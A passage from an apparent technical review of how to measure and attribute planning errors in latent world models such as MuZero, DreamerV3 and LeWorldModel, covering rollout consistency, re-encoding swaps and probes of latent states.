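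Their measure of equivariance is latent rollout consistency. Start one rollout in each of N test episodes, unroll the model for H steps with the recorded actions, and compare the results with the re-encoded latents. They compute a score for each latent coordinate and weight it by how much that coordinate varies between episodes. If every coordinate varies, this simplifies to

$$\text{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z_i - \hat z_i \rVert^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z_i - \bar z \rVert^2}$$

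where $\hat z_i$ is the unrolled latent in episode i, $z_i$ is the re-encoded one, and $\bar z$ is the average re-encoded latent. A score of 1, or 100%, means perfect prediction. Always predicting the average latent would score 0, and a model can do worse than that.

Dividing by the variation prevents a model from raising its score just by shrinking all its latents, but encoding only what is easy to predict can still raise the score. If each episode has a differently coloured background and the encoder records only the colour, a dynamics function that returns its input unchanged would score 100%.

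The score also depends on the labelling. Suppose a latent has two coordinates with equal variance, and the model predicts the first perfectly but does no better than guessing the mean on the second, so its score is 50%. Doubling the first coordinate everywhere, and adjusting the networks to match, quadruples that coordinate's variance and raises the score to 80% without changing the agent's behaviour. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) avoids this problem by dividing the error in each coordinate by that coordinate's variance before averaging, but relabellings that mix coordinates can still change the result.

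### High reward with poor consistency

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simulated tasks. In Pendulum and CartPole, the agent has to swing a pole upright and balance it, and in Reacher it moves a two-jointed arm to a target. They trained four copies of each model on rendered images and four on the true physical state. The test set had 1,000 episodes of random play per task, each 100 steps long.

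DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which both train on rewards, solved tasks from images even though their latent predictions went wrong within a few steps. On CartPole, consistency after ten steps was about 64% for DreamerV3 and 30% for TD-MPC2. LeWorldModel scored 97% on the same measure but failed the task.

LeWorldModel's lead may come partly from its training data. Half of that data came from the same kind of random play as the test set, while the other two models learned from their own play. But unfamiliar actions can't fully explain the gap, because TD-MPC2 scored 97% when it learned from its own play using physical states. Learning from images must account for much of TD-MPC2's drop.

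To find out what information the encoder had kept, they trained probes to read physical quantities from the latents. They expressed each error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Errors were 0–7% for positions in most conditions, and 3–22% for velocities. Velocities were much harder to read when the model had learned from images, as expected, since a single image does not show how fast things are moving.

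They then trained new image-based models on CartPole and supplied the true velocities to the encoder, though not to the dynamics during the rollout. TD-MPC2's consistency after ten steps rose from 30% to 81%. LeWorldModel's rose from 97% to nearly 100%, but DreamerV3 did not benefit. Better consistency brought little extra reward, and some of the results show how loosely the two can be related:

| Model on CartPole | Consistency after 30 steps | Reward |
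|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, physical state | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus velocities | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel, physical state | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel, one image plus velocities | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 lost almost all its long-range consistency but hardly any reward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest the policy and value networks may compensate for the poor dynamics. LeWorldModel has no policy or value network, so its planner depends on the rollout. Swinging up the pole takes much longer than 30 steps.

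*world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz et al., 2026) found the same mismatch with a stricter measure. It tested whether each unrolled latent was closer to the correct re-encoded latent than to 512 others, a test that a collapsed model fails. Averaged over the same three tasks, its best model passed 71% of the time after one second and had a consistency of 98%. Yet that model scored 232 out of 1,000 on CartPole, where TD-MPC2 scored 894 despite an average consistency of 16%. The two agents also choose actions differently, so their dynamics are not the only difference between them.

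### Noise in the dynamics and noise in the encoder

Low consistency can come from a bad encoder, bad dynamics or both. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider studied this on CartPole in a setting where they knew the cause. Their planner searched with the true simulator instead of a learned model, and they added increasing amounts of noise in one place at a time.

In the first version, the planner used the true physical state and the dynamics were noisy. In the second, the dynamics were also noisy, but the planner used a version of the state scrambled by a fixed nonlinear function that loses no information. In the third, the dynamics were exact, but the encoder that unscrambled the state was noisy.

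| Corruption | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Consistency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy dynamics | Perfect | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Noisy dynamics, scrambled state | Poor even without noise | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Noisy encoder, exact dynamics | Stays high | Stays high | Collapses | Can stay high |

Probes can't detect noisy dynamics because they read only the encoder's output. A linear probe also gives a false alarm when the state is scrambled, even though no information is lost. Consistency detects the problem in every case but doesn't identify its source.

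The noisy encoder is the most important case for attribution because its rollouts are inconsistent even though the dynamics are exact. An engineer would naturally blame the dynamics, since the physical state is easy to read from the latents. The inconsistency comes from a small encoding error that grows during the rollout. For example, if the dynamics double an error in the pole's angle every five steps, an encoding that is off by half a degree leads to a prediction off by 32 degrees after 30 steps. The planner probably copes because it gets a new encoding each time it chooses an action, so the errors don't build up over the episode.

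Another experiment suggests that the encoder is a source of error in learned models. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained LeWorldModel on CartPole states that they had scrambled with zero to three layers of a fixed, invertible network. The physics and the available information were the same each time. Consistency and reward both fell as they added layers, and the model solved the task only with zero or one layer. The drop must have started with the difficulty of unscrambling the input. But the encoder and the dynamics function g train together, so a poor encoding may also have made g harder to learn, and we can't tell how much each contributed to the fall in consistency.

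### Faithfulness and value equivalence

A MuZero model can violate both conditions of faithfulness, injectivity and equivariance, without making any error that matters for planning. If the encoder ignores an irrelevant moving background, states that differ only in the background share a latent, which violates injectivity. The dynamics function violates equivariance if it returns latents that the encoder would not produce from any observation, even if the heads make correct predictions from them.

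The two-state model from *Proper Value Equivalence* has the right values but never leaves the state it starts in. It does worse in this comparison. If each state is its own latent, the model's predicted latent after one step is always wrong.

*Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) describes a standard stricter than value equivalence but weaker than full faithfulness. It allows two histories to share a latent if, for every action, they have the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the next latent. The encoder may then ignore the background, but the information it keeps must evolve consistently. For a MuZero agent that only has to play one game, this seems a more reasonable requirement than full faithfulness.

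Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider want a model that can be reused for any task in the same environment. Injectivity makes sense for that purpose because a new task might reward something in the background. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) similarly argues that latents for forecasting and latents for decisions can't be judged by the same probe.

Faithfulness also makes errors easier to attribute. If the environment is deterministic and the model is faithful, every unrolled latent equals the encoding of the observation that would actually follow. A wrong value at that latent is therefore a wrong value for a real observation, so the error comes from the value head. This reasoning doesn't apply to an unfaithful model.

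How much a low score matters depends on what the model was trained to do. TD-MPC2's loss pulls the predicted latent towards the next encoded one, so a low score means that training has not achieved one of its objectives. MuZero's loss has no such term, so a low score would be weaker evidence of a fault. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did not test MuZero.

### Drift towards familiar latents

Unrolled latents can also look normal but describe the wrong situation. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the Dreamer agents' recurrent state-space model, which combines a memory vector with a randomly sampled part. They trained it on four simulated control tasks, five times each.

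To estimate the model's uncertainty, they trained five extra networks to predict the next latent and measured how much their predictions disagreed. Disagreement is usually high in situations unlike the training data. They ran 50-step imagined rollouts from the most and least familiar starting points. A decoder turned the latents into body positions, which they compared with the simulator's positions after the same actions.

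From unfamiliar starts, the disagreement among the five networks began high but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar starts. The real error kept growing in both cases. By the end of a rollout, the networks predicted similar but incorrect states. The model also predicted more reward than the simulator gave. When Berger and colleagues instead updated the latent with the real observation before each one-step prediction, the predicted rewards were accurate and the position errors stayed small or shrank.

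Their explanation is that the dynamics pull rollouts towards regions of latent space that are common in the training data. If a simulated cheetah is about to fall, for example, the model might gradually return to latents typical of normal running, where the five networks agree and the predicted reward is high. Plots of the rollouts show this kind of movement, though Berger and colleagues call this evidence qualitative. A comparison model that predicted physical states directly became unstable when started from unfamiliar states, and its uncertainty stayed high.

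This is almost the reverse of what de Vries and colleagues saw in MuZero, where the unrolled latents moved away from the encoded ones. The error would also be easier to attribute, because g would be returning the encoding of the wrong real situation. Measuring the distance from an unrolled latent to the nearest familiar encoding would miss this error, so the comparison has to use the encoding of the observation that actually followed the same actions.

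## Replacing predicted latents with encoded observations

An experimenter can replace an unrolled latent with the re-encoded one and see what changes. This shows how much the difference between the two harms the agent, which the distance between them doesn't measure. This replacement is the closest thing to oracle substitution that MuZero allows.

### Splitting a value error in two

Suppose the agent takes k actions from time t. Write v(z) for the value head's output at latent z, and V for the true value of the situation at time t + k under the agent's policy. The planner's error is $v(z_t^k) - V$. Subtracting and adding the head's output at the re-encoded latent gives

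$$v(z_t^k) - V = \big[v(z_t^k) - v(z_{t+k}^0)\big] + \big[v(z_{t+k}^0) - V\big]$$

This decomposition is exact for any networks because the head's output for the re-encoded latent is added and subtracted, so it cancels. Suppose the head outputs 6 for the unrolled latent and 9 for the re-encoded one, and the true value is 10. The total error is 6 − 10 = −4. The first term is 6 − 9 = −3 and the second is 9 − 10 = −1, so encoding the real observation reduces the error from −4 to −1.

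The −3 and the −1 each mix several causes, so calling them the dynamics error and the encoder error would be inaccurate. The −3 is the difference between the same head's outputs at two latents. It can be large because g predicted the wrong future, or because the head is inaccurate on a latent that no real observation produces. If h failed to encode an enemy at time t but encoded it from a later frame, part of the −3 also comes from that omission.

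The second term doesn't involve g, since the latent comes straight from the encoder. It combines error from information that h dropped with error from information that h kept but the head misread.

### Refitting the value head

An engineer can split the second term by freezing the encoder and training a new value head, v\*, on re-encoded latents and the returns that followed them. If v\* outputs 9.8 at the re-encoded latent in the example, then −0.8 of the −1 came from the old head, because retraining the head alone removes it. The other −0.2 may come from information missing from the latent, or the new head may need more data or capacity.

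One situation is weak evidence, so it is better to do this over many held-out games. If v\* outputs the average true value of all situations that share a latent, the squared errors add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v - V)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(v - v^*)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(v^* - V)^2\big]$$

Suppose h gives the same latent to two equally common situations worth 5 and 9. The best possible head outputs 7. If the old head outputs 8, its mean squared error is 5, of which 1 comes from the head and 4 from the encoder. If single-episode returns replaced V, random variation in those returns would also increase the error attributed to the encoder.

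Refitting can show how much of the first term comes from the head as well. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) did this for a learned planning cost, a head that estimates how many frames separate a latent from the goal. The mean errors, in frames, on the model developers' own released network were:

| Latents used to train the head | Error on real encodings | Error on imagined latents |
|---|---|---|
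| Real only | 10.37 | 18.04 |
| Real and imagined | 7.37 | 8.21 |

Training the head on imagined latents cut the gap between real and imagined latents from 7.67 frames to 0.84, with the world model unchanged. Most of the gap therefore came from using a head that had never trained on imagined latents. A second version of the world model, with a much lower one-step prediction error, had almost no gap even with a head trained only on real encodings (12.47 against 12.86). Since a better predictor or a better-trained head can close the gap, it can't be attributed to either component alone.

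MuZero trains its value head on unrolled latents as well as encoded ones, so this effect should be smaller within the five steps that training covers. It could return in deeper searches.

### Finding the step where the error enters

An engineer can also divide the first term by time. The agent could have predicted the situation at t + 3 from any of the observations leading up to it, and a log contains them all. Continuing the invented example:

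| Last real observation used | Steps unrolled | Value predicted for t + 3 |
|---|---|---|
| t | 3 | 6.0 |
| t + 1 | 2 | 6.2 |
| t + 2 | 1 | 8.8 |
| t + 3 | 0 | 9.0 |

The differences between neighbouring rows are −0.2, −2.6 and −0.2, which add up to the −3. Almost all of the change comes with the observation at t + 2, so the engineer should look at that frame. If it shows something that couldn't be predicted from the earlier ones, there may be no fault. Otherwise, the likely sources of the error are g's prediction of that step and the encoding it started from.

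### Cancellation and chance

The two terms can have opposite signs. If the head outputs 10 for the unrolled latent and 6 for the re-encoded one, and the true value is 10, the terms are +4 and −4. The planner's value was correct, and the swap introduces an error of 4 points. Percentages are also misleading when the signs differ. With outputs of 6 and 11 and a true value of 10, the terms are −5 and +1, so the first accounts for 125% of the total error of −4. It is safer to report both terms with their signs.

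Errors can also cancel across states. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* measured the squared first term in 500 recent and 500 early self-play games. It then averaged the values of 15 or 30 consecutive states before comparing them, to imitate how a search averages the values below a node. In Go, the averages were much more accurate than the single values because overestimates and underestimates cancelled. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference, which suggests that the errors mostly had the same sign. Equally large first terms could therefore harm search much more in one game than in another. These agents were trained with a decoder, so plain MuZero might behave differently.

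In a random environment, the first term can be large even when no network has made a mistake. In the earlier example, where an action leads to L or H with equal probability, g can return a latent that the head correctly values at 5, but the re-encoded latent has a value of 0 or 10. The first term is then +5 or −5, and its mean square is 25. An engineer reading the log would attribute this difference to an error in g, when it comes from the environment's randomness. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions to future work.

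The remedy is to restore the starting state, repeat the same actions many times with fresh randomness, and average the head's outputs before subtracting. Both terms are then zero, but this tests only the expected value at that latent. A deeper search from it could still go wrong, as Jiang's two-step example showed.

### Actions the agent did not take

A log mostly contains actions that the agent's search favored. If the search undervalued the best move and the agent didn't play it, the log has no observation of the move's result to encode, and the experimenter needs a resettable simulator to play it.

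The rejected moves matter because one bad estimate can make a planner fail. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans a planner considers limits its shortfall. If no predicted cost is off by more than ε, the chosen plan costs at most 2ε more than the best one, because its predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's and each of the two predictions can be off by ε. The average error over logged play doesn't limit the shortfall in this way, since it can be tiny even if the prediction for one plan is far off.

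*PhyLatent* (2026) applied the swap to individual failures. It took three planning steps from failed episodes of a block-moving task, restored the simulator to each, and executed candidate plans the planner had evaluated. It then compared the cost of each candidate's predicted future with the cost of its encoded real future. This is a good way to investigate a particular bad decision because it tests the options the planner had at that moment.

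The simulator also has to supply all the input the encoder needs. MuZero's Atari encoder takes 32 frames, so the experimenter must record the frames along the way as well as the last one. Some nodes have no observation to encode, because MuZero's search can continue past the end of a game. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* found that such nodes became more common in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game, as the game neared its end and as the search grew. The value head's predictions still matched the real result for about ten steps beyond the end. Experimenters can measure the total error at these nodes because the result is known, but they can't split it without a re-encoded latent.

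### Three hundred plans from the same start

Min, Li and colleagues carried out the most thorough version of this swap in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*. Their planner samples action sequences, keeps those with the smallest squared latent distance to a goal image, and samples again near them. It doesn't use a learned value to score plans.

They used four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped object to a target pose (PushT), moving an agent between two rooms (TwoRoom), moving a jointed arm (Reacher) and moving a block (Cube). From each starting point, they restored the simulator and executed the same 300 plans, each up to 25 environment steps long. This gave them a predicted latent, an encoding of the real outcome and a physical distance from the goal for every plan.

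This let them rank the plans by predicted cost and by the cost of the encoded outcome, and compare each ranking with the physical one. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree completely, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For LeWorldModel, with 64 starts per task, the correlations were:

| Task | Predicted outcome | Encoded real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| TwoRoom | 0.060 | 0.300 |
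| Reacher | 0.464 | 0.975 |
| Cube | 0.020 | 0.033 |

On Reacher, the encodings of the real outcomes ranked the plans almost perfectly, so most of the ranking error came from the model's predictions of those outcomes. Prediction also worsened the ranking on PushT, where even the encoded outcomes ranked the plans less accurately than on Reacher. On both tasks, the 30 plans ranked best ended physically closer to the goal when the planner scored encoded outcomes instead of predicted ones. On TwoRoom, encoded outcomes improved the overall ranking, but the improvement in the 30 plans ranked best was too small to distinguish from zero.

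Selecting 30 plans with each cost also produced very different sets. The two sets shared 2.6 to 4.1 plans on average, depending on the task, compared with 3 expected from random selection.

Cube is different because even the real outcomes gave no useful ranking, so a perfect predictor would not have helped this planner. The fault lies in the encoder or in the use of latent distance as the planning objective, and the test can't distinguish between them. The latent might contain the block's position, but that position might have little effect on the distance. Min and colleagues found the same failure in all five model families they tested, and ties between equally good plans didn't explain it.

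*CARE-WM* (2026) describes a similar test with two measures. Rollout accuracy is the agreement between predicted and realised latent costs, and planning-cost alignment is the agreement between realised latent costs and physical costs. These measures correspond to the two terms of the value identity, but they can't be read as shares of the total because correlations aren't additive.

To get shares that add up, Min and colleagues used the physical error of the chosen plans. They compared the 30 plans with the lowest predicted cost, the 30 with the lowest encoded cost, and the 30 that were physically best. On Cube, replacing predictions with encodings changed the average physical error by at most 0.082 in any model family. The remaining gap to the physically best plans was between 0.316 and 0.433. They call these numbers descriptive rather than causal shares.

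### When the swap makes planning worse

Results were more mixed for four other model families: PLDM, another joint-embedding planner; PreJEPA and DINO-WM, which predict the features of a pretrained vision network; and DreamerV3. Using encoded outcomes improved both the ranking and the best 30 plans in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

In PLDM on Reacher, replacing predicted outcomes with encoded ones seems to have done harm. The average physical error of the chosen plans rose from 1.14 to 1.59. The ranking over all 300 plans improved slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737, so the harm was among the plans ranked best. This is a point estimate from 64 starts, but it shows why Min and colleagues don't treat encoded outcomes as an upper limit on performance.

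Those figures also depend on how many frames PLDM received. With fewer frames, its predicted costs had a correlation of only 0.444 on the same plans. An engineer who had run only that version would have attributed the error to the predictor, although it came partly from the input. DreamerV3 has a related complication. Its encoded outcomes use the real observations along the way, so the swap replaces its inference about the whole path as well as its prediction of the end.

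The same test can show which part of a model is lagging during training. Over ten epochs on PushT, LeWorldModel's prediction error fell by 82%. Encoded outcomes already ranked plans fairly well after the first epoch, with a correlation of 0.595 that ended at 0.631. The correlation for predicted outcomes rose only from 0.056 to 0.188, so the predictor remained far behind the encodings throughout training.

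### Errors that all plans share

The split of the latent error into a shared offset and a part that differs between plans works as follows. Let $p_j$ be the predicted latent for plan j, $z_j$ the encoding of its real outcome, and $\bar p$ and $\bar z$ their averages over all K plans from one start. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert p_j - z_j\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar p - \bar z\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \lVert (p_j - \bar p) - (z_j - \bar z)\rVert^2$$

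The first part is the centre error, the distance between the two averages. The second is the response error, the model's error in predicting the differences between plans. The split is exact because deviations from an average sum to zero.

Min and colleagues repaired one part at a time. A centre repair shifts all the predictions by the same amount so that their average is right. A response repair keeps the predicted average and gives the plans their true differences. Here is an invented case with three plans, latents of a single number and a goal at 10:

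| Plan | Encoded outcome | Prediction | After centre repair | After response repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Third | 3 | 5 | 1 | 7 |

The third plan actually ends closest to the goal, but the model ranks the first plan highest. The centre error is 16 and the response error is about 2.7, so repairing the centre removes 86% of the squared error, yet the planner still selects the first plan. When the response is repaired instead, the planner correctly selects the third plan, even though this removes only 14% of the squared error.

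With the goal at 4, the third plan is still the best, and this time the uncorrected predictions rank all three plans correctly. Either repair on its own reverses the order. The two errors had cancelled each other, much like the false transitions and rewards in the two-state model from *Proper Value Equivalence*.

A centre repair changes the difference in cost between plans i and j by $2\langle \bar p - \bar z,\; p_i - p_j\rangle$. A shared shift therefore affects the ranking only through its component along the differences $p_i - p_j$. A shift perpendicular to all of these differences has no effect, however large it is.

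### The larger error and the more useful repair

The main experiment used 256 new starts per task and the four further model families, again with 300 plans per start. As mentioned earlier, centre error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations, but response repair was more useful in six of those. It gave better results on both measures, the ranking and the physical error of the best 30 plans:

| Model | Task | Extra rank correlation from response repair |
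|---|---|---|
| PreJEPA | PushT | 0.24 |
| PreJEPA | TwoRoom | 0.26 |
| PreJEPA | Reacher | 0.29 |
| DINO-WM | Reacher | 0.24 |
| DreamerV3 | PushT | 0.19 |
| DreamerV3 | TwoRoom | 0.14 |

These results held after correction for 80 comparisons. In the other ten combinations, at least one contrast was unclear, but none clearly favoured centre repair on either measure.

The most striking example is DINO-WM on Reacher, in an earlier sample of 64 starts. Centre repair removed 92% of the squared error but left the rank correlation almost unchanged at 0.635. Response repair removed less than 8% of the error but raised the correlation to 0.836, which is higher than the 0.700 from the fully correct encodings.

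The comparison somewhat favours response repair, which uses the true differences among 300 plans, while centre repair uses one true vector per start. It shows which error affects the planner more, but not which would be easier to fix in training. Min and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the centre error explained the six cases, but it did not distinguish them from the other ten.

Min and colleagues found the opposite on some tasks in a separate study with LeWorldModel. They again chose the 30 plans that scored best under each repair, but then averaged the plans' actions and executed the result. Centre repair led to better outcomes than response repair on PushT and Reacher, with no clear difference on TwoRoom or Cube. Averaging didn't create this advantage, because individual plans on PushT and Reacher also tended to do better under centre repair. The two studies differ in their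 models, starting points and way of judging a plan, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. For now, there is no general rule about which part to repair first.

### Whether better predictions improved planning

These repairs use future observations, which no agent has when it plans. Min and colleagues therefore tried to train better predictors. They froze LeWorldModel's encoder and fine-tuned its predictor with each of six losses on four tasks, with three random seeds each, for 72 runs in all.

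Ordinary squared-error training has a weakness here. Let g be the size of the predicted differences between plans relative to the true ones (not the dynamics function), and c the cosine similarity between the two sets of differences. The response error, relative to the size of the true differences, is

$$Q = (1 - c^2) + (g - c)^2$$

If c is 0.3, shrinking the predicted differences to 30% of their true size gives the lowest error. The model then looks more accurate without having learned more about the direction of each action's effect. Fine-tuning on PushT seems to have done this over long rollouts, where the relative size fell from 0.71 to 0.25 with no clear improvement in direction.

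Some of the other losses reduced the response error. The best example was on Reacher, where a loss on the changes between successive latents lowered it by 8.4%. But when the planner replanned as it normally does, the success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5. Min and colleagues tested two of the new losses this way on all four tasks, and none of the eight comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning showed a clear gain or loss. The intervals are wide enough to include a useful improvement, so this is weak evidence that the repairs don't matter. Nobody has yet used the diagnosis to produce a confirmed improvement in planning.

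### What carries over to MuZero

All of these planners score plans by their distance to a goal, even DreamerV3, which normally learns a value network. The results can therefore bear on MuZero only by analogy.

The two-term identity carries over completely because it holds for any function of a latent. The method of testing many action sequences from one restored state also carries over. The split into centre and response doesn't carry over in its original form, because it relies on distances between latents, and relabelling can change those distances.

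But an engineer can apply the same idea to values. If the values of all actions are 3 points too low, a planner that takes the highest value still makes the right choice. Only errors that differ between actions can mislead it. Here is the earlier example with a second action added:

| Action | Head on unrolled latent | Head on re-encoded latent | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 9.5 | 8 |

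With unrolled latents, the values are too low by 4 for A and 3 for B, and the planner correctly chooses A. With re-encoded latents, the errors shrink to −1 and +1.5, but the planner chooses B, which is worth 2 points less. An engineer who looked only at the error for A would have concluded that the unrolled latent was the main problem.

### A search over re-encoded nodes

The full version of the test for MuZero is a tree search in which every latent comes from a real observation. Each node stores a simulator state and the recent frames. To add a node, the search restores its parent's state, takes the action in the simulator, and records the real reward and the new observation. The encoder turns the frames into a latent, from which the heads compute the value and the policy prior. The search is otherwise unchanged and never calls the dynamics function g.

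Two refinements would make the result easier to interpret. The first is to keep the tree from an ordinary search and recompute only the values at its nodes. This matches the fixed set of plans that Min and colleagues used, and it separates errors in the values from their effect on which branches the search explores. The second is to use real rewards with unrolled latents, which would isolate errors in the predicted rewards. In a random environment, the simulator also needs fresh randomness each time it restores a state, or the search will plan with advance knowledge of random outcomes.

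Hamrick and colleagues came closest to running this test with their simulator search. They don't say how its nodes got their latents, but they presumably encoded the observations. This search scored a median of about 2 points higher than the normal agent at its usual search budget. At 625 simulations per move, searching with the learned model scored a median of 4.7 points lower than that baseline. The simulator's benefit at an equal budget was therefore probably closer to 7 points, although medians don't subtract exactly.

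Hamrick and colleagues compared planning with the learned model g and planning with a simulator on unfamiliar mazes in Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman. The score began to fall beyond 125 simulations per move with the learned model, and held up longer with the simulator but was falling by the time the search reached 3,125 simulations. The simulator's transitions were correct, so its decline must come from the networks still in use. They attribute it to the value function and the policy prior, but errors in the encoder would have the same effect.

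He et al. ran a partial version of this experiment, but their random play removes the value errors that the identity is meant to split. As of late 2026, no published study seems to re-encode the nodes of a fixed MuZero tree or report both terms of the identity for the same nodes.

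## Probes and interventions on latent states

Replacing an unrolled latent with a re-encoded one shows how much the difference between them matters, but doesn't identify the difference. In a game, the unrolled latent may no longer encode where an enemy is, or may encode the wrong position for the player. To find out, researchers train probes, small models that predict a chosen quantity from the latents. They also intervene by changing an action or a latent and checking whether the model's response matches the environment's.

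### Training a probe

The experimenter freezes the agent, so that training the probe cannot change the latents. They then collect latents $z_i$ together with the true value $s_i$ of some quantity, such as an enemy's position. A linear probe predicts the quantity as a weighted sum of the latent's numbers. Ridge regression, a common method, chooses the weights w and the offset b that minimise

$$\sum_i \big(s_i - w^\top z_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

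where the last term keeps the weights small. A nonlinear probe uses a small neural network instead. Maes and colleagues use linear probes to test whether the information is easy to read off, and nonlinear ones to test whether it is there at all, perhaps in a tangled form.

The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe that does no better than always predicting the average, and negative for a probe that does worse. Probes should be tested on whole episodes they have not seen, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider held out a fifth of their episodes. Their shuffled-label control pairs each latent with the true quantity from some other moment, so the control probe has nothing to learn and its error gives a baseline for guessing.

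*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used linear probes to look for human chess concepts in each layer of AlphaZero's network at different stages of training. As a control, it also probed the network's input. A latent computed from the board can't contain more information about the position than the board does, and a powerful enough probe could compute any chess concept from the board alone. A high score at a deep layer is therefore informative only if it beats the score from the input. Even then, it shows only that the concept has become easier to read.

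Direct probing of MuZero is rarer. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* reads the latents by reconstructing observations from them.

### From a failed probe to faulty dynamics

Suppose a probe for the enemy's position has an R² of 0.95 on encoded latents but only 0.2 on latents that g has unrolled for five steps. The obvious conclusion is that g has lost the enemy and misled the planner. That conclusion needs four premises:

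1. The starting latent held everything needed to predict where the enemy would go.
2. The probe is as accurate on unrolled latents as on encoded ones.
3. The enemy's position affects the true value of the situation.
4. The value head uses the enemy's position.

The high score on encoded latents is evidence only about the enemy's position, so it does not establish the first premise. If h encoded the enemy's position but not its velocity, the probe would succeed at step 0 and fail at step 5, however good g is. Velocity is likely to be the missing information, since Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found velocities much harder to read than positions in models that learn from images. The premise also fails if the enemy moves at random.

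Results also depend on where in the model the experimenter reads. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested six places in DreamerV3, whose encoder computes scores for a set of categories and then samples a latent from the resulting probabilities. The scores passed a test for the current task quantities at all four checkpoints, but the sampled latent and the model's memory vector passed at none. A rollout starts from the sampled latent and the memory vector, so a good probe result on the scores would not show that the dynamics had that information.

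### Probes on unfamiliar latents

The second premise can fail even when the model is right. Suppose each latent has two numbers, and for every real observation both equal the enemy's position. A ridge probe will average the two. Now suppose g returns latents whose second number is always 0, and the heads and later calls to g use only the first number. With the enemy at position 4, the unrolled latent is (4, 0). The agent correctly treats this as position 4, but the probe outputs 2. MuZero's loss does not prevent this mismatch.

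Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, faced the same difficulty with real models. They searched for legal starting conditions from which a world model predicts badly. Most of their tests used LeWorldModel, with a probe to turn its latents into physical positions. In a two-room task, they kept the target fixed and changed only the agent's starting position. The average error in the predicted future positions rose from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels, but the probe's own error on encodings of the real frames rose only from 1.13 to 1.66 pixels.

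The difference of about 87 pixels may not come entirely from the dynamics. Shi and colleagues checked the probe on encoded latents, but it may be inaccurate on some of the predicted latents the search reached. Even on encoded latents from a pushing task, it was off by an average of 8.9 pixels for the block and 19.6 for the agent. They conclude only that the probe's error on real encodings can't explain the case alone, and they report their LeWorldModel results as failures of the model and probe together. As a partial remedy, they also tested models whose errors they could measure in visual features, without a probe.

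They call the division between model and probe untestable, which seems too strong. An experimenter can fit a second probe to the predicted latents, paired with the true later positions. If the error stayed near 89 pixels, that would be much stronger evidence against the model. If it fell to 5 pixels, the position would still be in the predicted latents, in a form the first probe had not learned to decode.

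In *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026) used probes to compare two versions of a dynamics model, one trained on single steps and the other on its own multi-step rollouts. The rollout-trained version had lower estimated errors at every horizon for all four physical quantities tested, although the estimates for a block's orientation were less certain. A mismatch with probes trained on encoded latents can't explain the difference, because the researchers fitted separate probes to each version's predicted latents.

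But the refitted probe can hide errors in g. If g always places the enemy two squares too far left, the refitted probe will learn to correct the shift and show no error, while a value head fitted to the encoder's latents may still give the wrong value. The original probe tests whether g represents the enemy as the encoder does, and the refitted probe tests whether g's latents still contain the enemy's position.

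### When the probe does the work

A refitted nonlinear probe can also do the computation that g is supposed to do. In Jiang's false model, the state is a record of every action so far. If that record also included the starting latent, the enemy's later position in a deterministic game would be a function of what the latent contains. A large enough probe with enough examples could learn the rules of the game and compute the position, even though the model has predicted nothing.

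Shuffled labels won't catch this, because shuffling destroys the relation the probe has learned to compute. A better control gives the same network the starting latent and the list of actions. If it does as well as the probe on unrolled latents, the probe's score is not evidence that g has predicted anything. This control is the counterpart of the input control for AlphaZero.

Linear probes are less able than nonlinear ones to compute a property that the latent state doesn't already represent, but they miss information encoded nonlinearly. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero for new chess concepts but considered only linear ones, and it acknowledges that others may be nonlinear. In some models, the choice between linear and nonlinear probes hardly matters. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) probed two Atari world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and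 Pong, and linear probes came within 0.06 of nonlinear ones.

### Irrelevant or unused information

The third premise is that the enemy's position affects value in the game. If the enemy is trapped behind a wall and can never reach the player, its position has no effect on value, and a value-equivalent model need not retain it.

The contents of the latents are a poor guide to what matters. De Vries and colleagues found that MuZero places Mountain Car states with similar values close together. This could mean that the latents keep only what affects value, or that they place states close together when they are a few steps apart, since such states also have similar values in this task. *Before We Adapt* (2026) tested whether the latents of TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, can be used to identify which room an observation came from. It concludes that learning a latent representation does not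 automatically remove physical details the agent doesn't need. With a simulator, one can test relevance directly, for example by moving only an enemy and measuring whether the agent's returns change.

Even if they do change, the fourth premise can still fail, because the value head may never have learned to use the enemy's position. It would then output the same wrong value from a perfect latent. In this case g has made a real error, but the error has not yet hurt the agent's performance. Vakalis cites earlier work on the same problem in language models by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who found that readable information need not affect a model's behaviour.

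### Good probe scores and bad planning

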